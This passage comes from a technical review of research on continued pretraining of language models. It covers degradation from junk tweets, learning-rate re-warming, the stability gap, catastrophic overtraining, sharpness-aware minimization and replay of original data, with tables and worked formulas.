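| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Scores mostly fell as the share of junk rose under the engagement definition, but under the semantic definition they changed little until all the tweets were junk. With one good tweet in five, Llama still scored as well on ARC as it did with no further training.

The semantic definition is much closer to what people usually mean by low-quality text. A model trained on 80% conspiracy theories and clickbait and 20% sensible commentary seems to lose very little on these two tests. Few real corpora are entirely junk, so the score at 100% is weak evidence of how a typical web corpus with some bad pages would affect a model.

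Llama also suffered more than most of the other models. The next table gives the fall in score from all-control to all-junk training.

| Model | ARC with reasoning, engagement | RULER, engagement | ARC with reasoning, semantic | RULER, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 18.7 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.7 | 20.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

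All the differences are in the same direction, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But the semantic definition hardly affected the three Qwen models, and the well-known fall from 72.1 to 57.2 on ARC comes from the model with the largest effect. Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B on the viral tweets, and its direct ARC-Challenge score fell from 57.8 to 52.7, nearly as large a drop as the 8B model's fall from 47.5 to 41.6. However, they give no control-tweet result for the larger model, so some of its loss may come from further training in general.

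The safety scores are harder to interpret. Under the engagement definition, Llama's AdvBench risk was 68.0 after training on control tweets and 88.8 after junk. Under the semantic definition, it was 83.8 after high-quality tweets and 84.4 after junk, compared with 61.4 for the copy not trained on tweets, so high-quality tweets raised the risk almost as much as junk did. Many kinds of further training can weaken a model's refusals, and tweet quality seems to make little difference once that has happened.

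Xing and colleagues also report that junk brings out "dark traits". On a multiple-choice personality test, Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 at the start, 39.7 after control tweets and 75.7 after viral ones. This result doesn't generalise well, and the scores vary so much that it's hard to see a personality change in them. The same score never rose above 2.6 in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama under the semantic definition of junk, it fell from 25.8 with no junk to 9.3 with 80% junk, then jumped to 46.1 with 100%.

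### Short tweets and popular tweets

The engagement definition combines tweet length and popularity, so Xing and colleagues separated the two. In one pair of training sets, one set had tweets of under 30 tokens and the other had tweets of over 100. In another pair, one set had tweets with over 500 interactions and the other had tweets with none.

Training on short tweets lowered Llama's ARC score with reasoning by 10.0 points compared with long ones, and training on popular tweets lowered it by 16.6 points compared with unpopular ones. On RULER, short tweets lowered the score by 16.9 points and popular tweets by 13.7. Length had a much larger effect than popularity on AdvBench, where short tweets raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popular tweets by 6.4.

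The popularity result is surprising, since a model isn't given the number of likes a tweet got. Length doesn't explain the result, because popular tweets make up 2.84% of the collection and 2.86% of its tokens, so they are about as long as the average tweet, and ignored tweets are slightly shorter. Duplicates and vocabulary don't seem to explain it either. In the full engagement comparison, the junk set had fewer exact duplicates than the control set (5.1% versus 14.1%) and a similar variety of words.

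A classifier gave the viral tweets an average score of 0.175 for negative sentiment, against 0.058 for the control tweets. The viral tweets also contained more anger and more uses of "I" and "me". Xing and colleagues treat these differences as possible explanations and don't claim to have tested them. An experiment that matched popular and ignored tweets for tone would be a good next step.

Another possibility is that the ignored tweets in the control set were unusually harmless. About a fifth of the set consisted of duplicates or near-duplicates. A model learns repeated text quickly, after which the text produces small gradients and leaves the model closer to where it started.

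The long tweets in the control set may also not be especially good text. A standard tweet at the time was limited to 280 characters, which is roughly 70 tokens of ordinary English. Many tweets with more than 100 tokens probably contain strings of links, hashtags and usernames, which tokenizers split into many small pieces.

Tweet length could also have affected the number of training updates. With 1.22 million tokens each, the viral set contains more than 40,000 tweets and the control set at most about 12,000. Llama trained on batches of eight examples. If each example was a single tweet, the model received over three times as many updates from the viral set, which could do extra damage regardless of the tweets' content. If the software packed tweets into sequences of equal length, the number of updates was about the same.

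### Skipped reasoning

After further training on viral tweets, Llama often answered without any reasoning, even when the prompt asked for it. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the wrong answers by type. The model trained on viral tweets gave 501 wrong answers, 74.8% of them without reasoning. A model trained on tweets chosen only for being short gave 402 wrong answers, 29.8% of them without reasoning.

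In absolute numbers, the viral-tweet model gave about 375 wrong answers without reasoning, and the other model gave about 120. The viral-tweet model made fewer errors of all other kinds combined, but it also had fewer chances to make them, because an answer with no reasoning steps can't contain a mistaken step.

This suggests that much of the fall on ARC came from a weaker habit of writing out reasoning before answering. The direct ARC score, which doesn't depend on written reasoning, fell by only 5.9 points, compared with 20 when the model was supposed to reason. Training on C4 showed the same pattern, with a drop of 2.3 points on the direct test and 10.6 on the reasoning test. Web pages and tweets rarely contain a question followed by numbered steps towards an answer, so next-word training on either may weaken the habit, which Meta had worked to instil.

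Xing and colleagues tested this idea by asking the damaged model to criticise and revise its own answers. It skipped less reasoning but made more mistakes overall. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism instead, six rounds brought the rate of skipped reasoning close to the baseline, and many of the answers improved. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage isn't limited to the format of the answers. The first result supports this to some extent, since accuracy didn't recover when the model skipped less reasoning. The second is less informative because GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, also corrected factual and logical errors, which accounted for a good deal of the improvement.

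### Attempts to undo the damage

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair Llama with more training. They increased the Alpaca data from 5,000 examples to the full 50,000, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the viral tweets. In separate runs, they trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or 1.2 million tokens of control tweets before the usual instruction tuning. The Alpaca examples helped most, but the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the baseline on ARC with reasoning, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on AdvBench.

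They take this as a sign of lasting damage, but these remedies were weak, especially for reasoning. Training on C4 had lowered an undamaged copy of Llama's score on the same ARC test by 10.6 points, so it was unlikely to restore the damaged model's score. Alpaca's answers are mostly short and contain little step-by-step reasoning. Llama's original instruction training was also far more extensive than training on 50,000 examples. A fairer test would train the damaged model on worked solutions to other science questions, or on data closer to what Meta originally used.

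Instruction tuning had already recovered much of the loss on RULER. Llama scored 29.6 after training on the viral tweets and 71.8 after the standard 5,000 Alpaca examples, and the gap between junk and control shrank from 51 points to 19. On the direct ARC test, the gap grew slightly, from 5.2 points to 7.1. Poor instruction-following therefore explains much of the gap on RULER, but apparently none of the gap on ARC.

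### How far the result extends

The model trained on only 3.7 million tokens, from three passes through a corpus of 1.22 million. Gemma's longer run on SlimPajama used about 16,000 times as many. It's remarkable that so little text had such a large effect, but the short run also means that the experiment measures how a chat model responds to a brief, abrupt change of style. A longer run might degrade performance further, or it might allow the model to recover.

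Repeating the tweets doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lower scores. Llama scored 72.3 on RULER after one pass through the viral tweets and 91.7 after one pass through the control tweets. Two more passes lowered each score by only a point or two.

The learning rate affected the amount of harm far more. Xing and colleagues normally used 0.00001. At a tenth of that rate, Llama scored 87.6 on RULER after the viral tweets and 91.9 after the control tweets, so most of the damage disappeared, although the model also learned less about tweets. At ten times the normal rate, even the control tweets brought the score down to 40.3. The viral tweets did more harm than the control tweets at every rate.

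Each condition seems to have had only one training run, and the figures aren't entirely consistent. For a mixture of half junk and half control, one table gives a RULER score of 80.0 and another gives 85.2. The baseline on the direct ARC test is 47.5 in one place and 53.2 in another, perhaps because the model that scored 53.2 wasn't trained on Alpaca examples. Differences of two or three points therefore don't mean much, though differences of 15 or 20 are still meaningful.

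Xing and colleagues used tweets, and they don't claim that long forum arguments or video comments would have the same effect. Their result doesn't seem to have been independently replicated yet. The most valuable replication would start from a model with no instruction training, such as the version of Gemma that Bae and colleagues used, to show whether low-quality text damages what a model learned in pretraining or mainly the chat behaviour it was trained in afterwards.

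### Further training on better text

Seto and colleagues tested whether switching to better text raises a model's scores. They used the French and German parts of RedPajama2, a lightly filtered web corpus. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on this text without further filtering for 150,000 or 200,000 steps, then on filtered text for 50,000 more. Within 20,000 to 30,000 steps of the switch, or roughly 20 to 30 billion tokens, the model's scores rose to about what they would expect from a model trained on filtered text from the beginning.

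This comparison is cleaner than most because the good and bad text came from the same web crawl. The training also started from a model without instruction training, so the gain can't come from restored chat habits. In related French experiments that trained models from scratch, the expected gain from filtering was modest, with the average over six benchmarks rising from 48.4 to 50.4.

That gain came mainly from ARC. ARC-Easy rose by 4.5 points and ARC-Challenge by 3.7, while WinoGrande fell by 1.1. The filter favours text that resembles chatbot answers and simple explanations, and such text helps with ARC's school science questions. Gemma's largest losses on SlimPajama were also on ARC, perhaps because SlimPajama has fewer clear explanations than Google's corpus.

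*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that models can learn new knowledge from highly rated text without catastrophic forgetting. The study trained six open models, including Gemma 3 1B, on FineWeb-Edu pages rated at least 3.5 or 4 out of 5. This fits the idea that high-quality text is safer to train on, but only a parallel run on poorly rated pages could show that quality made the difference.

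Human ratings of text quality have predicted model performance less well. For *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) hired linguists to judge paragraphs from four web corpora in smaller European languages. They then continued training XLM-R on each corpus. XLM-R is a different type of model, a multilingual one that learns by filling in missing words. In the two best-rated corpora, MaCoCu and OSCAR, about 84% of paragraphs were proper running text, compared with 79% in CC100. But training on CC100 produced the best model, and training on OSCAR produced the worst. Because OSCAR was also the smallest corpus, the researchers checked the models after a fifth of the training, when size should matter less. The CC100 model was still the best, and the other three were about equal.

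CC100 is the corpus that XLM-R was originally trained on, so its familiarity may have mattered more than its quality. That would support distribution shift as an explanation for degradation. The linguists also used a rather basic rubric, which separated sentences from broken fragments but didn't measure whether the sentences were informative. Nearly every version of XLM-R beat the starting model, including most of those trained on mC4, where about a fifth of the paragraphs were in the wrong language or weren't running text.

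Low-quality text can even help a model that trains on it from the start. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters had the lowest loss on three cleaner corpora when they were trained on the unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order. A model with 15 million parameters got worse, but one with 330 million eventually got better with most of the mixtures. They think the shuffled documents still taught the larger model which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

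The filtered sets were at a disadvantage because the strictest filter left only 2.1% of the text, which the models had to repeat many times. Even so, the result suggests that bad text isn't always harmful when the models also train on good text, as they always did in these experiments. Similarly, in the tweet mixtures, a one-fifth share of good tweets was enough to prevent the losses from semantically bad ones. The main risk in continued pretraining may be a new corpus that contains only bad text.

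### Text written by other models

A growing share of web text comes from language models, and it doesn't clearly fit any of these definitions. It is usually fluent and often informative, so quality classifiers may rate it highly, but it tends to be less varied than human writing. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) compared the perplexity of synthetic and human text and found that synthetic text lacked the long tail of high-perplexity passages that human text has.

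This loss of variety could build up from one model to the next. Suppose one document in a million mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn about the disease, and neither can later models trained only on its output. Researchers call this progressive loss *model collapse*.

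Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues tested for model collapse in continued pretraining in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*. Their framework, collapsebench, trains a model, has it generate text, filters the text and trains the next model on the result. Accuracy fell consistently over repeated rounds when synthetic text made up a large share of the training data. Filtering the synthetic text reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

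A single round of training on synthetic text is much less risky than repeated rounds. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that one round of large-scale pretraining on synthetic text doesn't necessarily harm a model, and that the right kind, mixed with natural text, can help considerably. Textbook-style synthetic text did show some signs of collapse, which is a concern for filters that select for textbook style.

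Whether human text stays in the training data also matters. *Collapse or Thrive* compares ways of using synthetic data, including replacing all the real data in every round, and confirms that careful handling can contain the degradation. The average score may also hide some of the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) finds that, over repeated rounds of instruction tuning, synthetic examples can improve a model's stronger skills while its weaker ones decline.

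## The learning rate and the state of the starting model

Further training can make a model worse even when the kind and quality of the text stay the same. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained Pythia 410M on more text from the Pile, its original corpus. They raised the learning rate again at the start of the new run, and the model's loss on the Pile went up.

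### Why restarting is awkward

Pretraining usually begins with a short warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, and the rate then declines over the rest of the run, often to a tenth of the peak. Large steps make fast progress at first. But each step is partly noise because it is based on one small batch of text. At a high rate, the parameters also keep overshooting the lowest point in the directions where the loss is steepest. As the rate falls, the parameters settle and the loss drops.

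The size of this effect is easy to work out for a single parameter. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature h, and each gradient includes random noise with variance σ². After many steps at a learning rate η, the loss averages

ησ² / [2(2 − ηh)]

above its minimum, which is about ησ²/4 when ηh is small. A rate ten times as high leaves the loss about ten times as far above the minimum. Raising the rate back to its peak therefore undoes the benefit of the earlier decay, whatever the text is about. Lowering it again restores that benefit.

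Large steps also move the parameters further from their starting values, and this effect can last. If the text is new to the model, much of the movement is towards a different minimum, and lowering the learning rate doesn't bring the parameters back.

Anyone who continues training from a finished checkpoint has to choose between keeping the low learning rate where pretraining ended and raising it again, known as re-warming. At the low rate, the model changes slowly and may never learn the new corpus well. With re-warming it learns faster but moves further from the weights it had settled into. Gupta and colleagues point out that lowering the rate at every update isn't a lasting solution either, because after enough updates the rate would be too small for the model to learn anything.

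### From the Pile to SlimPajama

Gupta and colleagues trained Pythia 410M on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, about as many tokens as it had already seen from the Pile. They tried peak learning rates of 0.00015, 0.0003 (the peak in its original training) and 0.0006, and reduced each to a tenth of its peak by 240 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained one model at a constant rate, presumably the low rate at which pretraining had ended, and another from scratch on SlimPajama.

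A higher peak learning rate lowered the final loss on SlimPajama but raised it on the Pile. All the re-warmed models ended with a lower loss than the model trained from scratch on SlimPajama. The model with a constant learning rate had the lowest SlimPajama loss for the first 100 billion tokens, but after 200 billion even the model trained from scratch had a lower loss.

This comparison probably understates how well re-warming works in short runs, such as the 15 or 60 billion tokens that Bae and colleagues used. At 100 billion tokens the re-warmed models were still at about two-thirds of their peak learning rate, so noise was still adding to their loss. A 60-billion-token run with its own complete decay would probably reach a lower loss.

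Gupta and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the tokens. After 50 billion tokens, the losses on both corpora were about the same for all four warm-up lengths. With no warm-up, the loss spiked during the first few steps and then came back down. A gradual warm-up doesn't seem to protect the model if the learning rate ends up just as high.

The run on more of the Pile lasted 50 billion tokens and used the same peak rates. The loss on the Pile rose at first much as it had during training on SlimPajama, then fell, but not to its starting level. Gupta and colleagues conclude that re-warming causes a significant part of the damage and that the models seem unable to recover from it.

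The second conclusion may be premature. If the rate followed the same 240-billion-token schedule as before, it was still above 90% of its peak when the run stopped, so the run ended before the rate fell far enough for the models to settle again. Still, this experiment is close to the control missing from Bae and colleagues' work, although it uses a smaller model and measures only loss.

Comparing the two runs helps separate the effect of re-warming from that of the change of text. During further training on the Pile, the model's perplexities on the Pile and SlimPajama rose and fell together, as if it had left a minimum and was returning to it. During training on SlimPajama, the model got better at SlimPajama but stayed worse at the Pile. Re-warming can explain a temporary rise on both corpora, but a lasting gap between them suggests that the change of text is responsible. Bae and colleagues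 measured Pythia 1B's higher perplexity on old books after the learning rate had declined, so it looks more like an effect of the change of text.

Gupta and colleagues did not use replay. A follow-up, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), combines replay with re-warming and then re-decaying the learning rate.

### The stability gap

Benchmark scores can also fall early in continued pretraining and then recover. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained OpenLLaMA 3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it every 5 billion. Its average score on four medical benchmarks fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting level. Meanwhile, its perplexity on Wikipedia articles about medical terms fell steadily. TinyLlama followed the same pattern,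 as did Pythia 410M when trained on RefinedWeb and tested on ten common-sense benchmarks.

The name *stability gap* comes from earlier work on image classifiers, which also lost accuracy on old classes abruptly and then regained some of it. The usual explanation is that the gradient has two parts, one that improves performance on the new task and one that preserves performance on the old task. The second part is almost zero at the start and grows as the model moves away from its old minimum, while the first part shrinks as the model gets better at the new task.

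In continued pretraining without replay, any recovery has to come from training on the new corpus. That is plausible for medical web pages, which still contain a lot of ordinary English. Guo and colleagues think the model first loses some of its ability to follow instructions and later regains it. OpenLLaMA had no instruction training, so they probably mean the ability to answer a question in a prompt.

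Their evidence for this explanation is limited. Common-sense scores also dipped and recovered, which fits it. They also found that the bottom five layers at first changed over 1.35 times as much as the top five, relative to their starting weights, which they interpret as a sign that too little of the gradient was protecting the top layers. But the size of these changes doesn't measure how the old loss affects the weights. Freezing the top five layers barely changed the final medical average (37.6, against 37.4 without freezing).

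The medical dip is also hard to interpret because OpenLLaMA started near chance on three of the four benchmarks in the final comparison. It scored between 25.4 and 25.6 on those three, where guessing gives 25, and 68.4 on the fourth, PubMedQA, so a real fall in the average would have had to come mostly from PubMedQA. The medical pages came from RefinedWeb, which Guo and colleagues describe as OpenLLaMA's pretraining data. The new text therefore differed from the original mainly in its share of medicine, and the optimizer restart or the learning rate may have caused part of the dip.

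The best learning rate differed between models. TinyLlama did best at 0.0003, and at 0.00003 it learned too little medicine to improve. OpenLLaMA did best at 0.00003, and its scores declined at 0.0003. Bae and colleagues used 0.0002 for Gemma, TinyLlama and Pythia, which may have suited some models better than others.

A stability gap could make a short experiment look worse than a long one. Xing and colleagues' models saw less than 4 million tokens of tweets, so they may have been tested at the bottom of a dip. A stability gap explains Gemma's results less well, because Gemma's average was lower after 60 billion tokens than after 15 billion, when a dip like OpenLLaMA's should already have ended. Guo and colleagues also saw an incomplete recovery when they trained Llama 3 8B on 5 billion medical tokens, repeated four times. Its medical average ended slightly below the start, even though its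 medical perplexity was much lower.

### Changing the data and the rate separately

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) tested shifted data and excessive learning rates separately. Wang trained Qwen3 0.6B for 300 steps on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, then trained copies of the result for another 600 steps, each in a different way. The runs are short and use instruction data, so they are closer to fine-tuning than to continued pretraining. The table gives the range of final losses over three random seeds.

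| Further training | Loss on Dolly | Loss on GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, ordinary rate | 2.53–2.55 | 1.38–1.39 |
| Dolly, 15 times the rate | 3.14–3.33 | 2.22–2.30 |
| GSM8K, 8 times the rate | 2.97–2.99 | 1.09–1.11 |
| Eight Dolly examples repeated, ordinary rate | 3.95–4.60 | 2.42–3.00 |

Training on familiar data at too high a learning rate made the model worse on both Dolly and mathematics. Training on mathematics made it better at mathematics and worse on Dolly, as one would expect from a change of data. But that run also used eight times the ordinary learning rate, so the decline on Dolly wasn't due to the data alone.

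Wang chose the learning-rate multiplier by trying four values with one seed. Training on mathematics at the ordinary rate raised the Dolly loss by only 0.05 nats compared with continuing on Dolly. The increase was 0.06 at twice the rate, 0.11 at four times, and 0.44 at eight times, so the harm from the same change of text depended heavily on the rate. In a separate 200-step test on Dolly, eight times the rate raised the loss by 0.23. The tests differ in length and starting point, so one increase can't safely be subtracted from the other, but the high rate clearly did some harm even without new text.

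A low learning rate doesn't always prevent damage either. Repeating eight examples at the ordinary rate did more damage than any other condition in the table.

Wang mainly wanted to find an early warning of such damage in the model's internal representations. One common measure, roughly the number of directions that the representations use, is supposed to fall when a model degrades. It rose when the model overfitted the eight examples, though one version fell under the high rate. An alarm that combined five measures gave an earlier warning than the loss on held-out text in only one of nine cases, by ten steps. The loss on held-out text from the earlier training seems to be the better alarm, at least for this small model.

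A lower learning rate might cause less forgetting only because the model learns less. To test this, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and two generations of OLMo, on conversations with an assistant. All of them lost some general ability. Among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at higher rates scored lower on six general benchmarks.

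Their explanation is that long steps are inefficient. They measured how far each step rotated the model's internal representations and how much it reduced the loss. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. If a step twice as long rotates the representations twice as far but reduces the loss only one and a half times as much, reaching the same loss takes a third more rotation. So a low rate can give a better trade-off if there is enough time to train with it.

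### Changing the data while the rate falls

The best arrangement of the data can depend on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) starts from a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate had stayed constant after warm-up, so the researchers could continue from the peak rate without re-warming. They trained the model on another 21 billion tokens, one-tenth of them mathematical. In some runs they put all the mathematical text at the end, and in others they introduced it earlier and mixed it with web text.

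| Learning rate | Best share of mathematics in the final stage | Loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 1.542 |
| Falling throughout | 20% | 1.611 |
| Falling once mathematics enters | 100% | 1.539 |

If the learning rate falls linearly to a fiftieth of its peak and all the mathematics comes in the last tenth of the run, the average learning rate on the mathematics is only 7% of the peak. Spreading the same number of mathematical tokens over the last half of the run, as 20% of the mixture, raises that average to 27%. With a constant learning rate, starting early has no such advantage, and updates made near the end have less time to fade.

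When the learning rate fell throughout training, saving the mathematics for the end generally gave a higher loss on both web text and mathematics. When the rate was constant, saving it for the end raised the loss on web text but lowered the loss on mathematics. An experiment that compares two ways of using a corpus under only one learning-rate schedule could therefore reach a conclusion that doesn't hold under others.

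The researchers then varied when the learning rate began to decay. In all 19 comparisons, the best result came from keeping the rate high after introducing the new text and lowering it only during the last 10% to 40% of the remaining training. This requires a checkpoint from before the decay, but companies usually release the finished model because it scores best.

### Can a model train for too long?

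The longer a model was pretrained, the harder it may also be to train further without degrading it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned them on Anthropic's collection of assistant conversations. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one with 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

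They call this *catastrophic overtraining*, though the fall was only 2% or 3%. The effect also depended on the task. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its image scores kept improving with longer pretraining, but its PIQA score after fine-tuning got worse. They found no overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to degrade at around 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

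The OLMo checkpoints come from a single run with a declining learning rate, so the later checkpoints had trained on more text and had also reached lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this confound. To remove it, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run.

They first added random noise to the finished models' parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on C4 more in models with longer pretraining, an effect they call *progressive sensitivity*. At first, longer pretraining improved the model faster than it increased the harm from noise, so the noisy model still got better. After a certain point, the harm grew faster and the noisy model got worse. This point came earlier with more noise.

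Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Choosing the best rate for each model helped in some cases but not all. Even at the best rate for each fine-tuning task, models pretrained for very long had worse C4 perplexity after training on GSM8K, Python code and two classification tasks. On two of the classification tasks, they also did worse at the task itself. A smaller rate could delay the damage, but then the model learned less.

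### How learning more can make a model more fragile

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a very simple network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Suppose that a feature has strength σ, each matrix has d rows and columns, and each parameter receives random noise with variance γ². Learning the feature then changes the expected loss of the noisy network by about

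(2dγ² − σ) × σ

The network gains σ² from storing the feature. But it stores the feature as a product of two numbers, and noise in either one gets multiplied by the other, which reduces the gain by 2dγ²σ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in noise damage, a net improvement of 3. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 but adds 0.15 in noise damage. Pretraining learns these weak features last, so if it runs long enough, each new feature makes the noisy network worse.

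Fine-tuning works differently because it changes features in a particular direction. In this network, it can change only features that pretraining has already learned, and a feature still at zero stays at zero. If longer pretraining learns a feature that the new task needs at a different strength, fine-tuning has one more feature to overwrite.

However, this only makes the final model worse if the two tasks need very different strengths of the feature. Without the feature, the pretraining loss is higher by the square of the feature's correct strength for the old task. With it, after complete fine-tuning, the loss is higher by the square of the difference between the strengths the two tasks need. For positive strengths, having the feature therefore leads to a higher loss only when the new task needs it more than twice as strongly as the old one did. Springer and colleagues prove that overtraining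 is inevitable under a condition of this kind. The proof doesn't show that it is inevitable in language models, which can also learn new features during fine-tuning.

### Is it the number of tokens or the learning-rate decay?

Rofin and colleagues blame the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. Their argument depends on *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For a single parameter with curvature h, each gradient descent step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, the distance grows with every step, so the model can't stay near a minimum with curvature above 2/η. This limit is about 6,700 at a learning rate of 0.0003 and about 67,000 at 0.00003. Lowering the rate therefore allows the model to settle in much sharper minima, where a later change to the parameters of the same size does more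 damage.

Language models are trained with optimizers that rescale each step, so these exact limits don't apply to them, and Rofin and colleagues say there is no definitive proof that they behave the same way. But they cite several studies in which a lower learning rate during pretraining led to sharper regions. Their explanation fits the OLMo-1B results well, because the later OLMo-1B checkpoints had trained at lower rates.

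This explanation accounts less easily for the controlled experiments, where the rate fell to zero in every run but models with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. A longer run does spend more steps at low rates, though, which may give sharpness more time to build up. Both explanations could be partly right. A third possibility is limited capacity, as in Marek and colleagues' experiments, but capacity alone doesn't explain why two models with the same fine-tuning loss forget different amounts when only the rate differs.

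Gupta and colleagues' results are more reassuring for continued pretraining. They also started from two earlier Pythia checkpoints, hoping that a less converged model would adapt more easily to SlimPajama, but the earlier checkpoints ended with higher losses on both SlimPajama and the Pile. This result doesn't rule out overtraining in a model like Gemma, because Pythia 410M had seen about 730 tokens per parameter, far fewer than OLMo-1B, and SlimPajama is fairly similar to the Pile. It is still a good reason to test an older checkpoint before choosing it.

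### Pretraining a model to withstand later changes

If sharpness causes the fragility, keeping sharpness low during pretraining should reduce later forgetting. Watts and colleagues tested this with *sharpness-aware minimization*, or SAM. At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Even a short move raises the loss a lot in a sharp region, so SAM steers training towards flatter regions. Each step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the compute.

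The experiments compared sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) with the standard AdamW optimizer for pretraining models of 20 to 150 million parameters, which were then fine-tuned on up to 10 million tokens. In the main test, a 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on program code. At the same loss on code, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%.

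SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even when their pretraining loss was equal, which suggests that SAM didn't help only by slowing pretraining enough to prevent overtraining. Its advantage also grew with longer pretraining. As AdamW models trained for longer, the loss became more sharply curved in the direction that fine-tuning moved them, and this happened more slowly with SAM.

Two changes that need less compute also helped. A higher peak rate during pretraining reduced later forgetting, even when it made the starting model slightly worse, and so did a shorter decay. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting. High rates therefore reduce forgetting when used in pretraining, because they keep the model out of sharp valleys,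 but increase it when used in later training, because they move the model further from where it has settled.

Watts and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from using SAM only while the rate decays, which adds about 10% to a run's compute. They tested this on two copies of OLMo-2 1B that had already had 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Both trained on 50 billion more tokens, one with SAM and the other with the usual optimizer. Before fine-tuning, the SAM copy was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 on OLMo's benchmarks against 43.2. After fine-tuning to similar losses, it had forgotten 31% less with one mathematical dataset, 22% less with another and 35% less with a set of general instructions. It also lost 40% less performance when they compressed its parameters to four bits each.

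A flatter starting model did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a collection of music texts, and Watts and colleagues don't know why. That exception matters because continued pretraining is often used to adapt a model to a specialist corpus. They also haven't tested whether a flatter starting model would still reduce forgetting after tens of billions of tokens of new text, which may move the parameters much further than fine-tuning does.

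## Mixing original data into the new corpus

Replay means mixing some of the original corpus, or a substitute for it, into the new training text. The training loss then covers both distributions, so it penalizes the model for getting worse at predicting the original kind of text.

If a quarter of the training text in the three-word example is old, a model that fits the mixture perfectly gives the words probabilities of 0.325, 0.2 and 0.475. Its loss on old text is 1.183 nats, compared with 1.500 for a model that fits only the new text. Its loss on new text is only 0.043 nats higher than that model's. With 5% old text, the loss on old text is still 1.421 nats.

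A real language model should benefit more from a small share of old data because context usually shows which kind of text it is processing. In the idealised model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, training on new text alone drives the weight on the old distribution towards zero. If 5% of the documents are old, the weight settles at 0.05 instead. The total loss on an old document then rises by at most log 20, or 3.0 nats, which is 0.003 nats per token in a 1,000-token document.

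Replay can also protect parameters that both kinds of text use, if the old loss curves much more sharply than the new one. Suppose training on new text alone would move a parameter by 0.1, and the curvature is 100 for the old loss and 1 for the new loss. The full move raises the old loss by 0.5 nats. With 5% replay, the parameter settles after moving 0.016, which raises the old loss by 0.013 nats and leaves the new loss 0.004 nats above its minimum. If the two curvatures were equal, the parameter would move 95% of the way, and replay would protect it very little.

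### From the Pile to SlimPajama and German

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* provides the most thorough measurements. The researchers trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then trained copies of it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a mild shift, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages, a strong one. Replayed Pile text replaced new text, so a run with 5% replay had 5% fewer new tokens and needed the same compute. Every run in the table raised the learning rate back to its original peak and then lowered it.

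For comparison, the researchers also trained models from scratch on both corpora together. The starting model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Replay share | SlimPajama runs: Pile loss | SlimPajama loss | German runs: Pile loss | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
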